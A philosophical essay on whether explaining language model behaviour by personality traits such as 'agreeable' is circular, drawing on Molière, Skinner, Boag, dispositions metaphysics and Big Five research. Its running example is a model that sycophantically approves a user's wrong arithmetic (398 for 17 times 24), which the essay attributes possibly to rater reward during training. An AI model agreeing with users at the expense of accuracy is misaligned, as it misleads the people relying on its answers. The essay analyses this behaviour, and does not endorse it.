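# The circularity objection to explaining language model behavior by personality traits

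## What the objection says and where it comes from

The circularity objection is that naming a personality trait doesn't explain a person's behavior, because the trait is only a label for behavior of that kind. Suppose a man shouts at a waiter, and his friend explains that he is aggressive. A critic would answer that "aggressive" is only a word for people who shout at waiters and do similar things. Critics of trait psychology have raised this objection about people for most of a century. It is now relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people call them agreeable, cautious or even evil, and then use those descriptions to explain what the models write.

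Suppose a user tells a model that 17 times 24 is 398 and asks for help with the rest of a budget. The correct figure is 408, but the model replies that the numbers look good and continues from 398. When a colleague asks why, an engineer answers that the model is agreeable. The circularity objection is aimed at explanations like this one.

1. The engineer's only grounds for calling the model agreeable are its outputs: this reply, and perhaps others like it.
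2. By "agreeable" the engineer means that the model tends to produce outputs of that sort.
3. So "it agreed because it is agreeable" comes to "it agreed because it is the sort of model that agrees".
4. That adds nothing to the outputs. The engineer has renamed the behavior and has not explained it.

An explanation like this is circular in the sense used in *Explanation in personality psychology* (Boag, 2011), because its stated cause only redescribes the behavior it is meant to explain. The objection rests on a requirement that Boag takes from David Hume. A cause must come before its effect and be logically distinct from it, so that one can describe the cause without mentioning the effect. Otherwise the effect would already have to exist to cause itself.

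Steps 1 and 2 are premises, and either may be false of a given speaker. The engineer might have evidence besides the model's outputs, or might use "agreeable" to mean a state of the model that produces those outputs. Step 4 is also open to doubt, because a tendency covers replies that nobody has seen yet. The objection is strongest against someone whose explanation rests on a single bad reply.

### From Molière to Skinner

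The usual name for such an explanation, "dormitive virtue", comes from a joke in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). The comedy closes with a mock medical examination in comic Latin. Asked why opium induces sleep, the candidate replies that it contains a "sleep-inducing power" (*virtus dormitiva*) whose nature is to relax the senses, and the chorus declares him worthy to join the profession. He also says that physicians prescribe rhubarb and senna to purge bile because these drugs have a purgative power. When later examiners ask about treatments, he prescribes the same enema and purge for dropsy, asthma, plague and a rich man's fever. He could explain any drug's effect this way, so his explanations give him no reason to prefer one treatment to another.

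Hutchison, in *Dormitive virtues, scholastic qualities, and the new philosophies*, identifies the target of the lines as the late medieval scholastic doctrine of qualities. The scholastics were philosophers at medieval universities who worked in the tradition of Aristotle and often explained what a thing does by a power or faculty in it. Boag gives the example of the "pulsific faculty", which they used to explain why the heart beats. They had identified this faculty from the beating and could describe it only in terms of the beating.

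Criticism of this habit was well under way by 1673. In *Leviathan*, chapter 46 (1651), Hobbes traced a related error to grammar. He argued that the word "is" joins two names and marks that one follows from the other. In "a man is a living body", both names refer to the man, and "is" does not name anything further. A language could do the same job by placing the two names side by side. Its speakers would lack the words "essence" and "entity", which derive from the verb "to be", but would reason just as well. Hobbes concluded that philosophers who wrote of essences existing apart from bodies had mistaken a sign for a thing.

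John Locke's criticism was milder. Jolley (2021) recounts in *Locke and the Notion of Power* that Locke thought it affected to drop words like "faculty" and "power" from ordinary speech. He objected that philosophers had represented faculties "as so many distinct Agents", so that the will could act on the understanding as one person acts on another. On Jolley's reading, Locke believed that talk of powers need not be circular or empty, provided that nobody treated the powers as things and that, in the case of bodies at least, they rested on properties the bodies had anyway. Philosophers still argue over what a disposition such as fragility adds to the structure of the glass. The habit of explaining by faculties lasted well beyond Locke, and in 1785 Thomas Reid was still explaining moral judgment by a "moral faculty".

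The behaviorist B. F. Skinner raised the circularity objection against everyday psychological explanations in *Why Organisms Behave*, a chapter of his *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). People say that a man eats because he is hungry, smokes heavily because he has the tobacco habit, and plays the piano well because he has musical ability. Skinner argued that each of these explanations describes a single set of facts twice. He thought this was dangerous because people who believe they already have the cause will stop looking for it.

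Later in the book he traces how a trait word comes to be treated as a cause. An observer notices that someone is preoccupied with a mirror, remembers the legend of Narcissus and coins the adjective "narcissistic". The adjective becomes the noun "narcissism", which the observer then treats as the cause of the mirror-gazing, even though the behavior is all that anyone has observed.

Skinner accepted that trait measurements can be used to predict behavior. A test of mechanical ability, for example, may well predict success in a job. But he held that this is predicting one effect from another, because the same history produces both the test answers and the work. He argued that if items were added to the test without limit, it would eventually coincide with the job itself and leave nothing to predict, whereas a real cause could not be extended until it became its own effect.

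He also thought that even a real inner state was of little use to a science of behavior, since one would always have to go back to the outside conditions that produced it. He thought so partly because nobody in 1953 could reach into an organism and set the inner state directly. The circularity objection does not need this stronger view, so a reader can reject it and still accept his point about redundant descriptions.

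A year later the psychologist J. R. Maze used the term "verbal magic" for the fallacy of naming a kind of event and then using the name as if it explained events of that kind. Boag takes up the phrase and describes how researchers can do this unintentionally. They coin a term to describe a performance, forget that it was a description, and later use it as an explanation. Boag borrows an example from a 1990 article on intelligence by the psychologist Michael Howe: "my factory makes more goods than yours because it is more productive". A rival owner would learn nothing from this about machines, shifts or staff.

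### The Big Five, and what agreeableness covers

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a characteristic way. Psychologists disagree about whether the word refers to a summary of behavior, a disposition or an underlying cause, and much of the dispute over circularity comes from switching between these meanings. The best-known list of traits, the Big Five, was derived from language: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to *Observer Bias*, researchers have people rate long lists of words for human characteristics, then use factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups ratings that rise and fall together into a few broad dimensions.

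Agreeableness in this sense covers much more than agreeing. A widely used inventory divides it into trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. Going along with a user's arithmetic has some connection with compliance but fits poorly with straightforwardness. Honesty is also hard to classify. *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms* places it at the edge of the Big Five, between agreeableness and conscientiousness, whereas a rival six-factor model makes honesty and humility a broad factor of their own. So an engineer who says "agreeable" may mean the everyday word or the psychologist's, and the two support different expectations. A narrower term for the behavior in the budget example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy.

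Critics have raised the circularity objection against the Big Five. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* says that theorists propose the broad traits as explanations of the same behaviors they aggregated to form those traits. *Observer Bias* objects instead that some researchers present groupings of words as the biological core of individual differences, when the groupings may largely reflect how people use language.

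### Language models in brief

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The function's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. In pretraining, they have the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch they adjust the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, in the voice of a rude forum poster or a patient teacher.

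Later training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good replies, then have people or other models rate its replies, and adjust its weights to make highly rated replies more likely. If the raters like being told they are right, this stage can reward agreement.

In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed and only the prompt changes between conversations. The prompt is all the text the model receives, often including instructions that the user never sees. A persona prompt is text placed before a conversation to tell the model what character to play. Persona prompts make it harder to attribute traits to the model itself, since the same weights can produce a polite character in one conversation and a quarrelsome one in another. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) takes the view that language models have no intrinsic mind and only simulate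 human personality, and concludes that researchers should therefore keep to the methods they use on humans. If models only simulate personality, "because it is agreeable" can mean at most "because it is playing someone agreeable", and researchers would have to look for the cause in whatever led the model to play that character.

While a language model processes a prompt, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these and alter them partway through. In steering, for example, they add a chosen direction to the activations to change the output. Skinner objected that scientists could seldom observe inner states and could not manipulate them. Researchers can do both with a model's activations, though it takes further work to show that any pattern in them should be called a trait.

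To give a model a personality questionnaire, a researcher puts an item into the prompt, such as "I am considerate and kind to almost everyone", with a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, and tells the model to answer with a number. After the last item, the researcher reverses the scores for items where agreement counts against the trait, then averages all the scores. The answers are the model's self-report. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends adding behavioral scenarios and forced choices to the self-descriptions when measuring personality. It also warns that researchers cannot assume that a construct such as conscientiousness exists in a statistical model. Its worked example therefore uses the label "self-referential response consistency" instead of "LLM selfhood". The caution seems right, because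 a questionnaire answer is one more output. It may be a different output from the one that needs explaining, which gives it some value, but it does not show what produces the model's outputs.

An explanation can avoid trait words, and circularity too, and still be useless for telling one reply from another. "The model agreed because it predicts the next token" is true, but the same explanation applies to every reply in which a model corrects its user. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) considers next-token prediction as an objection to its own experiment, which tracked how models' confidence and the length of their explanations shifted with the conditions. It replies that next-token prediction explains a mechanism, but that describing the mechanism does not predict those results in advance. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly says that facts about matter in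 motion could in principle explain everything people do, but that such explanations work only in retrospect and predict nothing.

### Three faults under one name

People who call a trait explanation circular may have any of three faults in mind: a circular definition, circular evidence or reification. The engineer's remark about the budget may well have all three, but each fault can occur alone and has a different remedy.

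A circular definition is a fault in what the words mean, so more evidence cannot fix it. Suppose Howe's factory owner has never counted the goods and judges productivity from the electricity bill and the number of lorries at the gate. This evidence is independent of the count, and no one is treating productivity as an object somewhere in the building. Saying that the factory makes more goods because it is more productive still explains nothing, since "more productive" means "makes more goods". The owner needs a different claim, for example that the factory has newer machines.

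Evidence is circular when an explanation names a cause distinct from the behavior, but the behavior is the only evidence for that cause. Skinner's example is shell shock. In the First World War, people explained soldiers' disturbed behavior by damage that explosions had done to the nervous system. Such damage could have caused the behavior, but nobody had direct evidence of it. Skinner accepted inferences of this kind as legitimate theories and objected only to using them to explain the behavior they were based on. New evidence of the cause can remove the circularity without any change to the explanation's wording.

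B. F. Skinner found two faults in the explanation "he drinks because he is thirsty". If being thirsty means nothing more than tending to drink, the sentence is redundant. If it refers to an inner state, and the drinking is the only sign of that state, the explanation is spurious. But if an observer had independent information about the state, they could predict the drinking without knowing how long the man had gone without water.

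The same problem can arise in work on language models. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) includes the instructions for an automated judge that reads a model's response and scores it from 0 to 100 for a trait. For "hallucinating", the judge looks for fabricated facts that make the model appear knowledgeable when it is uncertain. For "evil", it looks for responses that seek to harm people out of malice and hatred. Both definitions mostly describe output, but they also refer to uncertainty and malice, which the judge can only infer from the text. This is a reasonable way to grade responses. It becomes circular only if someone then explains a cruel response by the model's high score for evil, when the score came from that response.

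Reification means treating a pattern or relation as if it were a thing or an inner property. It can be a mistake even when nobody uses the pattern to explain anything, so it doesn't require circular reasoning. Boag's simplest example is mistaking the difference between two people for a feature of one of them. Skinner's example is better for anyone who works with test scores. Quartz has a hardness of 7 on a scale from talc at 1 to diamond at 10 because it scratches the minerals below it and those above scratch it, so the number would have no significance in a world made only of quartz.

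A model's questionnaire answers might put it at the 90th percentile for agreeableness among fifty models. If the other forty-nine were replaced, it could drop to the 20th percentile even though its weights hadn't changed. A researcher who looks inside the model for the 90 has reified a rank. The researcher may still find something that helps explain the answers, as physicists found molecular structure behind the hardness of minerals, but it will not be the rank. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists a version of this mistake in research on models, called "bias reification", in which researchers interpret stereotypes that a model reproduces from its training text as the model's stable traits or values.

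### What an empty explanation costs

The engineer who called the model agreeable presumably wants it to stop approving wrong figures. The right fix depends on what produced the reply about the budget. The model may have failed to work out 17 times 24, in which case it needs better arithmetic or a calculator. Its raters may have rewarded agreement during training, in which case the ratings need attention. Or the prompt may have contained hidden instructions to be encouraging, which someone can delete. Calling the model agreeable is consistent with all three explanations, so it doesn't help the engineer choose between them.

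A trait word that only restates the reply it was meant to explain also doesn't predict other replies. It leaves open whether the model will accept a false claim about a drug dose, abandon a correct answer when a user disapproves, or praise a bad poem. Someone who means more by the word can make predictions about such cases and be proved wrong, which makes their explanation more informative than the one Molière's candidate gave. Without such predictions, the engineer is like the employer Skinner described, who has measured an applicant's traits but doesn't know what produced them, and so can only accept or reject the applicant.

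## Stating a trait explanation so that it can be judged

"Because it is agreeable" can answer several questions. An engineer may want to know why a model approved 398 in one conversation, why it approved 398 when another model corrected the figure, or why it approves wrong figures so often. The explanation can be informative for some of these questions but not others. This also depends on what the engineer means by "agreeable". People who argue about circularity tend not to specify which question they are asking or what they mean by the trait.

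### One reply, a difference between models, or a habit

Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, sets Molière's explanation of opium beside two others that mention the same virtue:

- Opium reliably induces sleep because it has a dormitive virtue.
- Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which has a dormitive virtue.
- Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue, and Sarah took none.

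Most complaints about dormitive virtues concern the general claim about opium. Taylor suggests that the claims about Laura are easier to accept, and one reason is that they narrow down why she is asleep. A doctor who finds her asleep doesn't know whether she is drunk, exhausted or concussed. If the doctor learns that she took opium, he can give her naloxone, which blocks its effects. Most of the information is in the word "opium", which names a substance the doctor can recognize by other means. But even "she swallowed something that makes people sleep" would help a little, because the doctor would know to check what she swallowed rather than look for a head injury.

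Kistler argues in *The Material Mind* that a substance with a dormitive virtue makes people sleep in general by definition, but whether opium put Laura to sleep on a particular occasion has to be investigated. She may have taken it with enough caffeine to cancel its effect, then fallen asleep hours later because she was tired. Likewise, a fragile glass can survive a fall, or break because it landed on a mine, so the claim that it broke because it was fragile rules out another possible cause.

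In the budget example, call the model that approved 398 model A, and suppose that model B, given the same prompt, replied that the figure should be 408. The three explanations become:

- A regularly approves users' wrong figures because it is agreeable.
- This reply approved 398 because it came from A, which is agreeable.
- A approved 398 and B corrected it because A is agreeable and B is not.

If "agreeable" means only that A regularly approves users' mistakes, the claim about what A regularly does is empty, but the claim about the single reply still has some content. Programs usually pick a model's tokens partly by chance, so a model that nearly always corrects its users will occasionally approve a mistake. Someone who attributes the reply to agreeableness is denying that this was one of those occasions, and probably also that A was unable to multiply 17 by 24.

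The comparison with B is the easiest of the three to check. An engineer can give both models the same prompt a hundred times. If A approves 398 in eighty replies and B in five, the engineer can improve the budget tool by switching to B, without knowing anything more about either model. The comparison would be misleading if the prompts differed, for instance because B's developer had added a hidden instruction to check all sums.

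However, a trait that stays the same cannot explain a change. Suppose A corrected 398 on Monday and approved it on Tuesday, with no change to its weights in between. If its agreeableness is a feature of the weights, it was equally agreeable on both days, so the difference must come from the prompts or from chance. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a similar point about people in 1949. A man who passes the salt out of politeness was polite long before dinner, so to explain why he passed it just then, we have to add that he heard his neighbor ask. Ryle concluded that dispositions such as politeness are not causes. Kistler replies, following John Stuart Mill, that lasting conditions can contribute to an effect as much as changes do. For example, a constant voltage helps determine the current in a wire. On that view, A's agreeableness can be part of the reason for Tuesday's reply, but it does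 not explain why that reply differed from Monday's.

### Three things "agreeable" can mean

As a summary, "A is agreeable" describes only what A has done, for example that it approved the user's figure in 150 of 200 logged conversations in which the figure was wrong. This description is true whatever caused those replies. Using it to predict A's next reply requires the assumption that A will continue to behave the same way.

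If the sentence describes a disposition, it is about what A would do. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, lists cowardly and sociable people alongside fragile glasses and elastic bands. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a person can be a coward without ever meeting danger. McCrae and Costa, two leading advocates of the Big Five, define traits as tendencies, which fits this reading best.

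The simplest definition of the disposition is that A would approve a wrong figure if a user stated one. Definitions of this form have counterexamples, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006). A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it wouldn't break if struck, because the packing "masks" its fragility, as philosophers put it. David Lewis imagined the opposite case, in which a man who hates Styrofoam tears a dish apart whenever he hears it being struck. The dish would break if struck, although it isn't fragile, so the man's intervention "mimics" fragility. Handfield, in *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*, has an example closer to personality. A man becomes violent when drunk, so a companion slips a sedative into his beer. The sedative removes the disposition before the alcohol can bring it out, so a log of his evenings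 would contain no violence.

A hidden instruction to check every sum could mask A's agreeableness, and an inability to multiply could mimic it, since a model that can't tell whether the answer is 398 or 408 may well approve either. An engineer can test for this inability by asking A for 17 times 24 without suggesting an answer, much as experimenters on sycophancy first check what a model answers when nobody has pushed it. If A reliably gives 408 but still approves a user's 398, an inability to multiply doesn't explain the approval.

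The usual fix is to add "in ordinary conditions" to the definition. But if ordinary conditions are just those in which A approves wrong figures, the definition is true whatever A does. To avoid this, Kistler requires separate evidence of whatever interfered. For example, a falling body covers less distance than the law of free fall predicts, and physicists attribute the difference to air resistance, which they can detect in other ways. Defenders of phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released, had no such evidence. Bodies gained mass when they burned, and the defenders could save the theory only by giving phlogiston a negative mass.

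Suppose model A corrects a user's wrong drug dose, and a colleague says that safety training has masked A's agreeableness. That is a fair defense if a version of A from before the safety training accepted the wrong dose. Without such evidence, the defense only protects the trait explanation from a failed prediction, as some chemists protected phlogiston theory by proposing that phlogiston had negative mass.

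David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would behave in the characteristic way in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, an account discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This suits language models because an engineer can run one on hundreds of prompts. It also makes sense of calling one model more agreeable than another, since the first would behave agreeably in a larger proportion of cases. But nobody has a good way to compare proportions among infinitely many possible cases. In practice, the result for a model depends on which prompts the engineer chooses. Prompts written only in the voice of hesitant users may produce a very different figure from prompts written in the voice of confident ones. Publishing the prompts helps, though the result then holds only for prompts of that kind.

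If "agreeable" names an underlying cause, it refers to a state of A that produces the approving replies. Philosophers call such a state the causal basis of the disposition. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, define it as the property that, together with the trigger, is causally sufficient for the characteristic behavior. If the disposition is probabilistic, the basis need only be sufficient for the relevant chance of that behavior. This version fits a language model, because a program picks the model's tokens partly at random. McKitrick explains that the basis in a glass is the silicon bonding, because under enough strain some of the bonds break and start a chain reaction. In A, the basis would be some feature of the weights that affects the activations when a user states a mistake.

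Skinner objected to "he drinks because he is thirsty" on either reading of "thirsty", and Taylor finds a similar pair of complaints, that dormitive virtues are either circular or mysterious. An engineer can avoid each complaint by switching to the other reading. If accused of circularity, the engineer can say that "agreeable" refers to whatever causes the replies. If asked how anyone knows about this cause, the engineer can point back to the log of 200 conversations.

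### Setting the questions against the readings

| Question | Summary of past outputs | Disposition | Underlying cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did A approve 398 in this conversation? | Empty as a cause. If the record leaves this reply out, it shows at most that the reply was typical of A. | Informative but thin. The reply came from a standing tendency, and not from a fluke or an inability to multiply. | Informative if there is evidence of the state besides this reply. Otherwise a guess. |
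| Why did A approve 398 when B corrected it? | Empty as a cause. A and B have differed before, and nobody has said why. | Informative. The difference lies in the models, so replacing A with B should usually change the reply. | Informative if there is evidence that A has a state that B lacks. Otherwise a guess that a researcher could test. |
| Why does A regularly approve wrong figures? | Empty. The record is the regularity. | Empty if the tendency is only to approve wrong figures. Informative if it is a wider tendency of which this is one case. | Nearly empty if the claim is that some state or other is responsible. Informative if the claim identifies the state and there is evidence for it. |

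The wider tendency in the bottom row is like electric charge. Kistler points out that a single charge gives an object several dispositions, including the dispositions to feel a force in an electric field and to attract an opposite charge. If "agreeable" works like "charged", then approving wrong sums, praising bad poems and abandoning correct answers under pressure all come from one property. An engineer who explains the sums by that property must also expect the other two behaviors, and is wrong if they don't occur. This doesn't explain why A has the wider tendency, and answering "because it is agreeable" would be circular, as in Molière's joke.

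The claim that some state of a model is responsible for its behavior is almost uninformative, because it is true of every habit a model has. For example, something in A's weights also helps to explain how often A uses commas.

### Whether dispositions cause anything

The disposition column of the table takes for granted that one can explain an event by citing a disposition. Some philosophers deny that dispositions cause anything, which would seem to put those answers in doubt. Prior and colleagues argue for this conclusion in four steps. Applied to a fragile glass that breaks when someone knocks it, their argument runs:

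1. Fragility must have a causal basis.
2. The basis, together with the knock, is enough to cause the breaking. As far as the glass's own properties go, there is nothing left for any other property to do.
3. Fragility is a different property from its basis.
4. So fragility does nothing.

Step 1 of the argument concerns a deterministic world, in which earlier conditions settle whether the object will break when someone knocks it. If it won't break, it isn't fragile. If it will, something about the object must combine with the knock to break it, and that is the basis of its fragility.

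They support step 3 with two arguments. First, different fragile things, such as a wine glass and an eggshell, have different bases. If fragility were identical to each basis, the bases would be identical to one another, and they aren't. Second, fragility could have had a different basis, but a property could not have been a different property, so fragility is not identical to its basis.

The conclusion also requires an assumption missing from the four steps, that an event with one sufficient cause cannot have another. This assumption looks like the weakest part of the argument. McKitrick rejects a similar principle, that a complete explanation excludes its competitors. Jonathan Schaffer, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that events often have more than one sufficient cause. For example, when a big round rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have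 been enough. Kistler adds that the presence of two sufficient properties need not be a coincidence if one determines the other, as a thing's small-scale properties determine its large-scale ones.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that trait explanations are empty. Two developers could train models that are equally agreeable but have quite different weights. By the reasoning of Prior and colleagues, agreeableness is therefore not identical to either set of weights, and the weights, rather than agreeableness, produce the replies. The engineer can accept all of this and still learn from "A is agreeable" that the approval of 398 was not due to chance and that B would be a better choice for budgets.

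David Armstrong rejected step 3. He held that brittleness is the microstructure of the brittle thing, which people pick out by what it does. His model was the gene. Biologists defined genes as whatever plays the main causal part in transmitting hereditary characteristics, and sections of DNA turned out to play that part. On this view fragility does break the glass, because fragility is the structure that causes the breaking. The wine glass and the eggshell remain a difficulty, because both are fragile but their structures differ. Stephen Mumford tried to meet this difficulty by identifying each object's fragility with that object's own structure.

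If Armstrong was right, A's agreeableness is a state of A and may really have caused the reply. But an explanation can cite a real cause and still be useless, as in "the cause of the fire caused the fire". Kistler compares "dormitive virtue" to the phrase "the cause of the event", which refers to the right thing without identifying it. Prior and colleagues' view, in turn, allows a trait explanation to be informative even though the trait causes nothing. So the dispute over causation won't settle whether a trait explanation is empty.

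Armstrong's view also requires a state that agreeableness is identical with. If one feature of A's weights makes it approve wrong sums and another makes it praise bad poems, there may be no single such state. Kistler warns against assuming that the basis must be a small part of the system. He attributes the capacity to pass on characteristics to the whole organism, because DNA is only part of the mechanism. The basis of A's agreeableness might similarly be a property of the whole network.

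According to J. L. Mackie, someone who calls sugar soluble is saying that it has some "occurrent ground", an actual feature that makes it dissolve, without saying what that feature is. Chemists can later identify it as something about the bonds between the molecules in the crystal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Mackie with Armstrong because both identify a disposition with its basis, but Mackie's formula shows how little a speaker claims by using a trait word. On his account, "The vase broke because it was fragile" means "something about the vase made it break when it fell", and "A approved 398 because it is agreeable" means "something about A made it approve the user's figure".

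That modest claim still requires the speaker to say what A is. Kistler discusses a nuclear reactor in which boron rods absorb neutrons and prevent an explosion. The uranium without the rods is disposed to explode, but the uranium together with the rods is not. A chatbot raises the same issue because it consists of a model's weights and usually some hidden instructions. With an instruction to be encouraging, it may approve wrong figures that the same weights would correct without the instruction. The claim about "something about A" could then be true if A is the chatbot and false if A is the weights.

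Frank Jackson, who had argued with two co-authors that dispositions cause nothing, later worked with Philip Pettit on how a property that causes nothing could still explain. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the flask cracks. Some particular molecule struck the glass hard enough to break the first bond. The water's temperature didn't break the bond, but it made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit called this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that certain things happen in a machine although electrical processes cause them. A person who knew only about the one molecule wouldn't know that the flask would have cracked without it.

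On this account, the fragility of a glass ensures that it has some structure that gives way under a knock. Citing fragility adds little here, because anyone who understands how the bonds in the glass fail can work out that other knocks would have broken it too. Citing a trait could add much more for A. A full record of the activations behind the approval of 398 would be an enormous list of numbers, and an engineer could hardly tell from it whether A would also have approved 146 as the product of 12 and 13. "A is agreeable", if true, would give the engineer reason to expect that it would. Jaegwon Kim objected that citing such a property only gives information about causes, and that the property isn't itself a cause. He may be right, but the information is useful to someone who needs to know what A will do next. The engineer still has to show that A's agreeableness makes approval likely in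 other cases, and program explanation doesn't supply that evidence.

Chakravartty (2003), in *The Dispositional Essentialist View of Properties and Laws*, argues that explanations citing dispositions are empty only in some contexts. Citing opium's disposition to cause drowsiness doesn't help someone who has asked why opium causes drowsiness. In other contexts, an explanation that cites a disposition can be incorrect, and Chakravartty argues that this means it isn't empty. "The vase broke because it was fragile" is incorrect if the vase was tough and somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. "A approved 398 because it is agreeable" is incorrect if A couldn't do the sum.

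This check is useful but weak. The explanation "A approved 398 because it usually approves wrong figures" can also be incorrect, but an engineer who found it correct still wouldn't know what to fix.

Taylor sets two conditions. An explanation must report something on which the fact depends, and the kind of dependence must suit the occasion. If the fact is that A regularly approves wrong figures, the summary reading fails the first condition, because a pattern doesn't depend on itself. Taylor illustrates the second condition with a scene from the sitcom *Police Squad*, in which a detective asks where a rock thrown through a window came from and the forensic scientist begins with the cooling of the Earth billions of years ago. Molière's candidate may have made the same mistake. Doctors usually want to know how a drug works, because that is what they can interfere with, so they need to hear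 that the morphine in opium binds to receptors in the brain. An engineer about to retrain A is in a similar position. But "A is agreeable and B isn't" may be all the explanation a customer needs to choose between them.

### Writing the explanation down

Before arguing about whether a trait explanation is circular, its author can write down four things.

1. The fact to be explained, including which system it is a fact about. "Model A, with no hidden instructions, approved 398 as the product of 17 and 24" is one fact. "Model A approves most wrong products" is another, and needs a different explanation.
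2. The contrast. A might have corrected the figure, as B did on the same prompt, or as A itself did the day before. If the trait was the same on both sides of the contrast, it cannot explain the difference.
3. The reading of the trait, in words that don't include the trait word. For example, "A tends to go along with what users assert, about figures and about other things." If the author can only restate the fact, the definition is circular.
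4. The evidence for the trait with the fact removed. To explain a single reply, the author crosses out that reply. To explain why A regularly approves wrong figures, the author has to cross out every conversation in which it did so, which may leave nothing. If nothing is left, the evidence is circular, although the explanation may still be true.

Suppose the engineer does this for the comparison with B. When the user doesn't suggest a figure, A gives 408 every time. In a separate test, A accepts 31 of 40 false statements about dates and places, and B accepts 4. The engineer can now write that A approved 398 where B corrected it because A tends to go along with what users assert and B does not. That explanation doesn't identify a state of A's weights, so it won't be enough for someone retraining the model. But it does more than redescribe the budget reply, and a colleague who doubts it can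 test both models on forty more false statements.

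## The replies trait psychologists have given

The engineer also tested models A and B on false dates and places, so the word "agreeable" covered more than the single case of the wrong product. McCrae and Costa (1995) defended trait explanations of people on similar grounds in *Trait explanations in personality psychology*. Boag rejects their defense but considers it the most noteworthy attempt of its kind.

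### Traits as underlying tendencies

McCrae and Costa agree with the critics that a cause must come before its effect, and that describing behavior is different from explaining it. They also accept that if a trait were only a summary of behavior, citing it to explain the same behavior would be circular. But they say they use "trait" to mean the underlying cause of a pattern of behavior.

Some trait psychologists take the cause of a pattern of behavior to be a tendency to think, feel and act in consistent ways, which people have to different degrees. Psychologists usually infer the tendency from the pattern, but McCrae and Costa see "no necessary proportionality" between the two. For example, a very extraverted lighthouse keeper could presumably spend most of the year in silence.

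In McCrae and Costa's model of the person, a trait is a distal (remote) cause of action. Over the years, traits and the surrounding culture influence which habits, attitudes and skills a person develops, which McCrae and Costa call "characteristic adaptations". These adaptations and the situation directly explain an action. Suppose a woman tells a joke at a dinner that has gone quiet. The direct explanation is the silence and her stock of jokes. The remote explanation is that she is extraverted, and so has spent more evenings than most people learning what makes others laugh. In later papers, which Boag quotes, McCrae described traits as deeper structures, grounded in biology, that psychologists can only infer from behavior and experience.

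People accept remote causes, such as dispositions, as explanations. In an experiment described in *How people explain their own and others' behavior*, participants explained actions by goals, by passing states and by dispositions. If Matthew carries an old lady's bag home, one can say that he wanted to help, that he felt sorry for her, or that he is the sort of person who readily feels sorry for others. But people's acceptance of an explanation doesn't show that it is a good one, since people also accepted the "pulsific faculty" as an explanation of the pulse.

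A claim of this kind about model A would have to be about its training, because A's weights stay fixed in ordinary use and it can't form habits from one conversation to the next. For example, the claim might be that an early version of A already tended to go along with whatever the preceding text asserted, and that this made A quick to learn agreement once raters began rewarding it. A developer who had kept copies of the weights from each stage of training could test this.

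McCrae and Costa also argue that a trait explanation is useful when it has "surplus meaning", meaning that it supports inferences beyond the data. They admit that explaining a pattern of aggressive behavior by a trait of aggressiveness might well be circular if nobody could say anything more about the trait. But someone who understands extraversion can predict behavior years ahead, make new predictions about what else goes with the trait, and recognize the odd form it takes in a particular person. The engineer who has watched A accept false dates would use surplus meaning to predict that A will also praise a bad poem.

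### Boag's objection to tendencies

Boag's reply starts from the principle, which McCrae and Costa share, that causes and effects must be distinct. He gives it a demanding interpretation.

1. If a cause is distinct from its effect, one must be able to say what the cause is without mentioning the effect.
2. A tendency is always a tendency to do something. "John tends to gossip" tells us what John does, and nothing about what in John makes him do it.
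3. So a tendency is a relation between a person and a kind of act. It is not a property that the person has independently of such relations.
4. So a tendency to gossip cannot be what causes the gossiping, and anyone who cites it as the cause has only mentioned the gossiping again.

Boag does not deny that something in John disposes him to gossip, but he complains that McCrae and Costa never say what it is, and that their other commitments make it hard to see what it could be. They exclude motives, wishes and attitudes from the traits, so a trait is not an ordinary psychological state. They also decline to equate traits with biological states, because different mechanisms could underlie the same trait in different people, or even in Martians with another kind of nervous system. They add that a tendency to seek out novelty is not the kind of thing a brain scan or a dissection could find. That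 leaves traits somewhere between biology and behavior, detectable only through the behavior, and Boag says such traits may as well have the status of the soul.

Boag also thinks that surplus meaning supplies the wrong kind of extra information. It helps predict further behavior, which he counts as an obvious practical benefit of trait research, but he wants information about the trait itself, beyond what it leads people to do. If a man boasts and interrupts, an acquaintance may correctly predict that he will also talk through films and still not know what produces any of this behavior. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* makes the related point that many causes combine to produce behavior, and that nobody can infer how those causes are arranged from the behavioral trends.

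This last objection seems right. Conscientiousness, for example, may predict how long people live because the questionnaire adds together many habits, such as wearing a seat belt and taking medicine on time, that each protect people in a different way. The total would predict lifespan well even if no single thing called conscientiousness made people live longer.

### Whether the demand also rules out electric charge

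The first step of Boag's argument is harder to accept, because it appears to rule out some of the best explanations in physics. Two balloons rubbed on a sweater push each other apart, and a physicist explains this by their electric charge. For two small bodies with charges *q*₁ and *q*₂ at a distance *r*, the force is

*F* = *k* *q*₁*q*₂ / *r*²

where *k* is a constant. If someone asks what charge is apart from its effects, the physicist has little to offer. Charge comes in amounts and has a sign, but both of these show up only in how charged things behave. Nobody knows of anything inside an electron that stands to its charge as molecular structure stands to the fragility of a glass.

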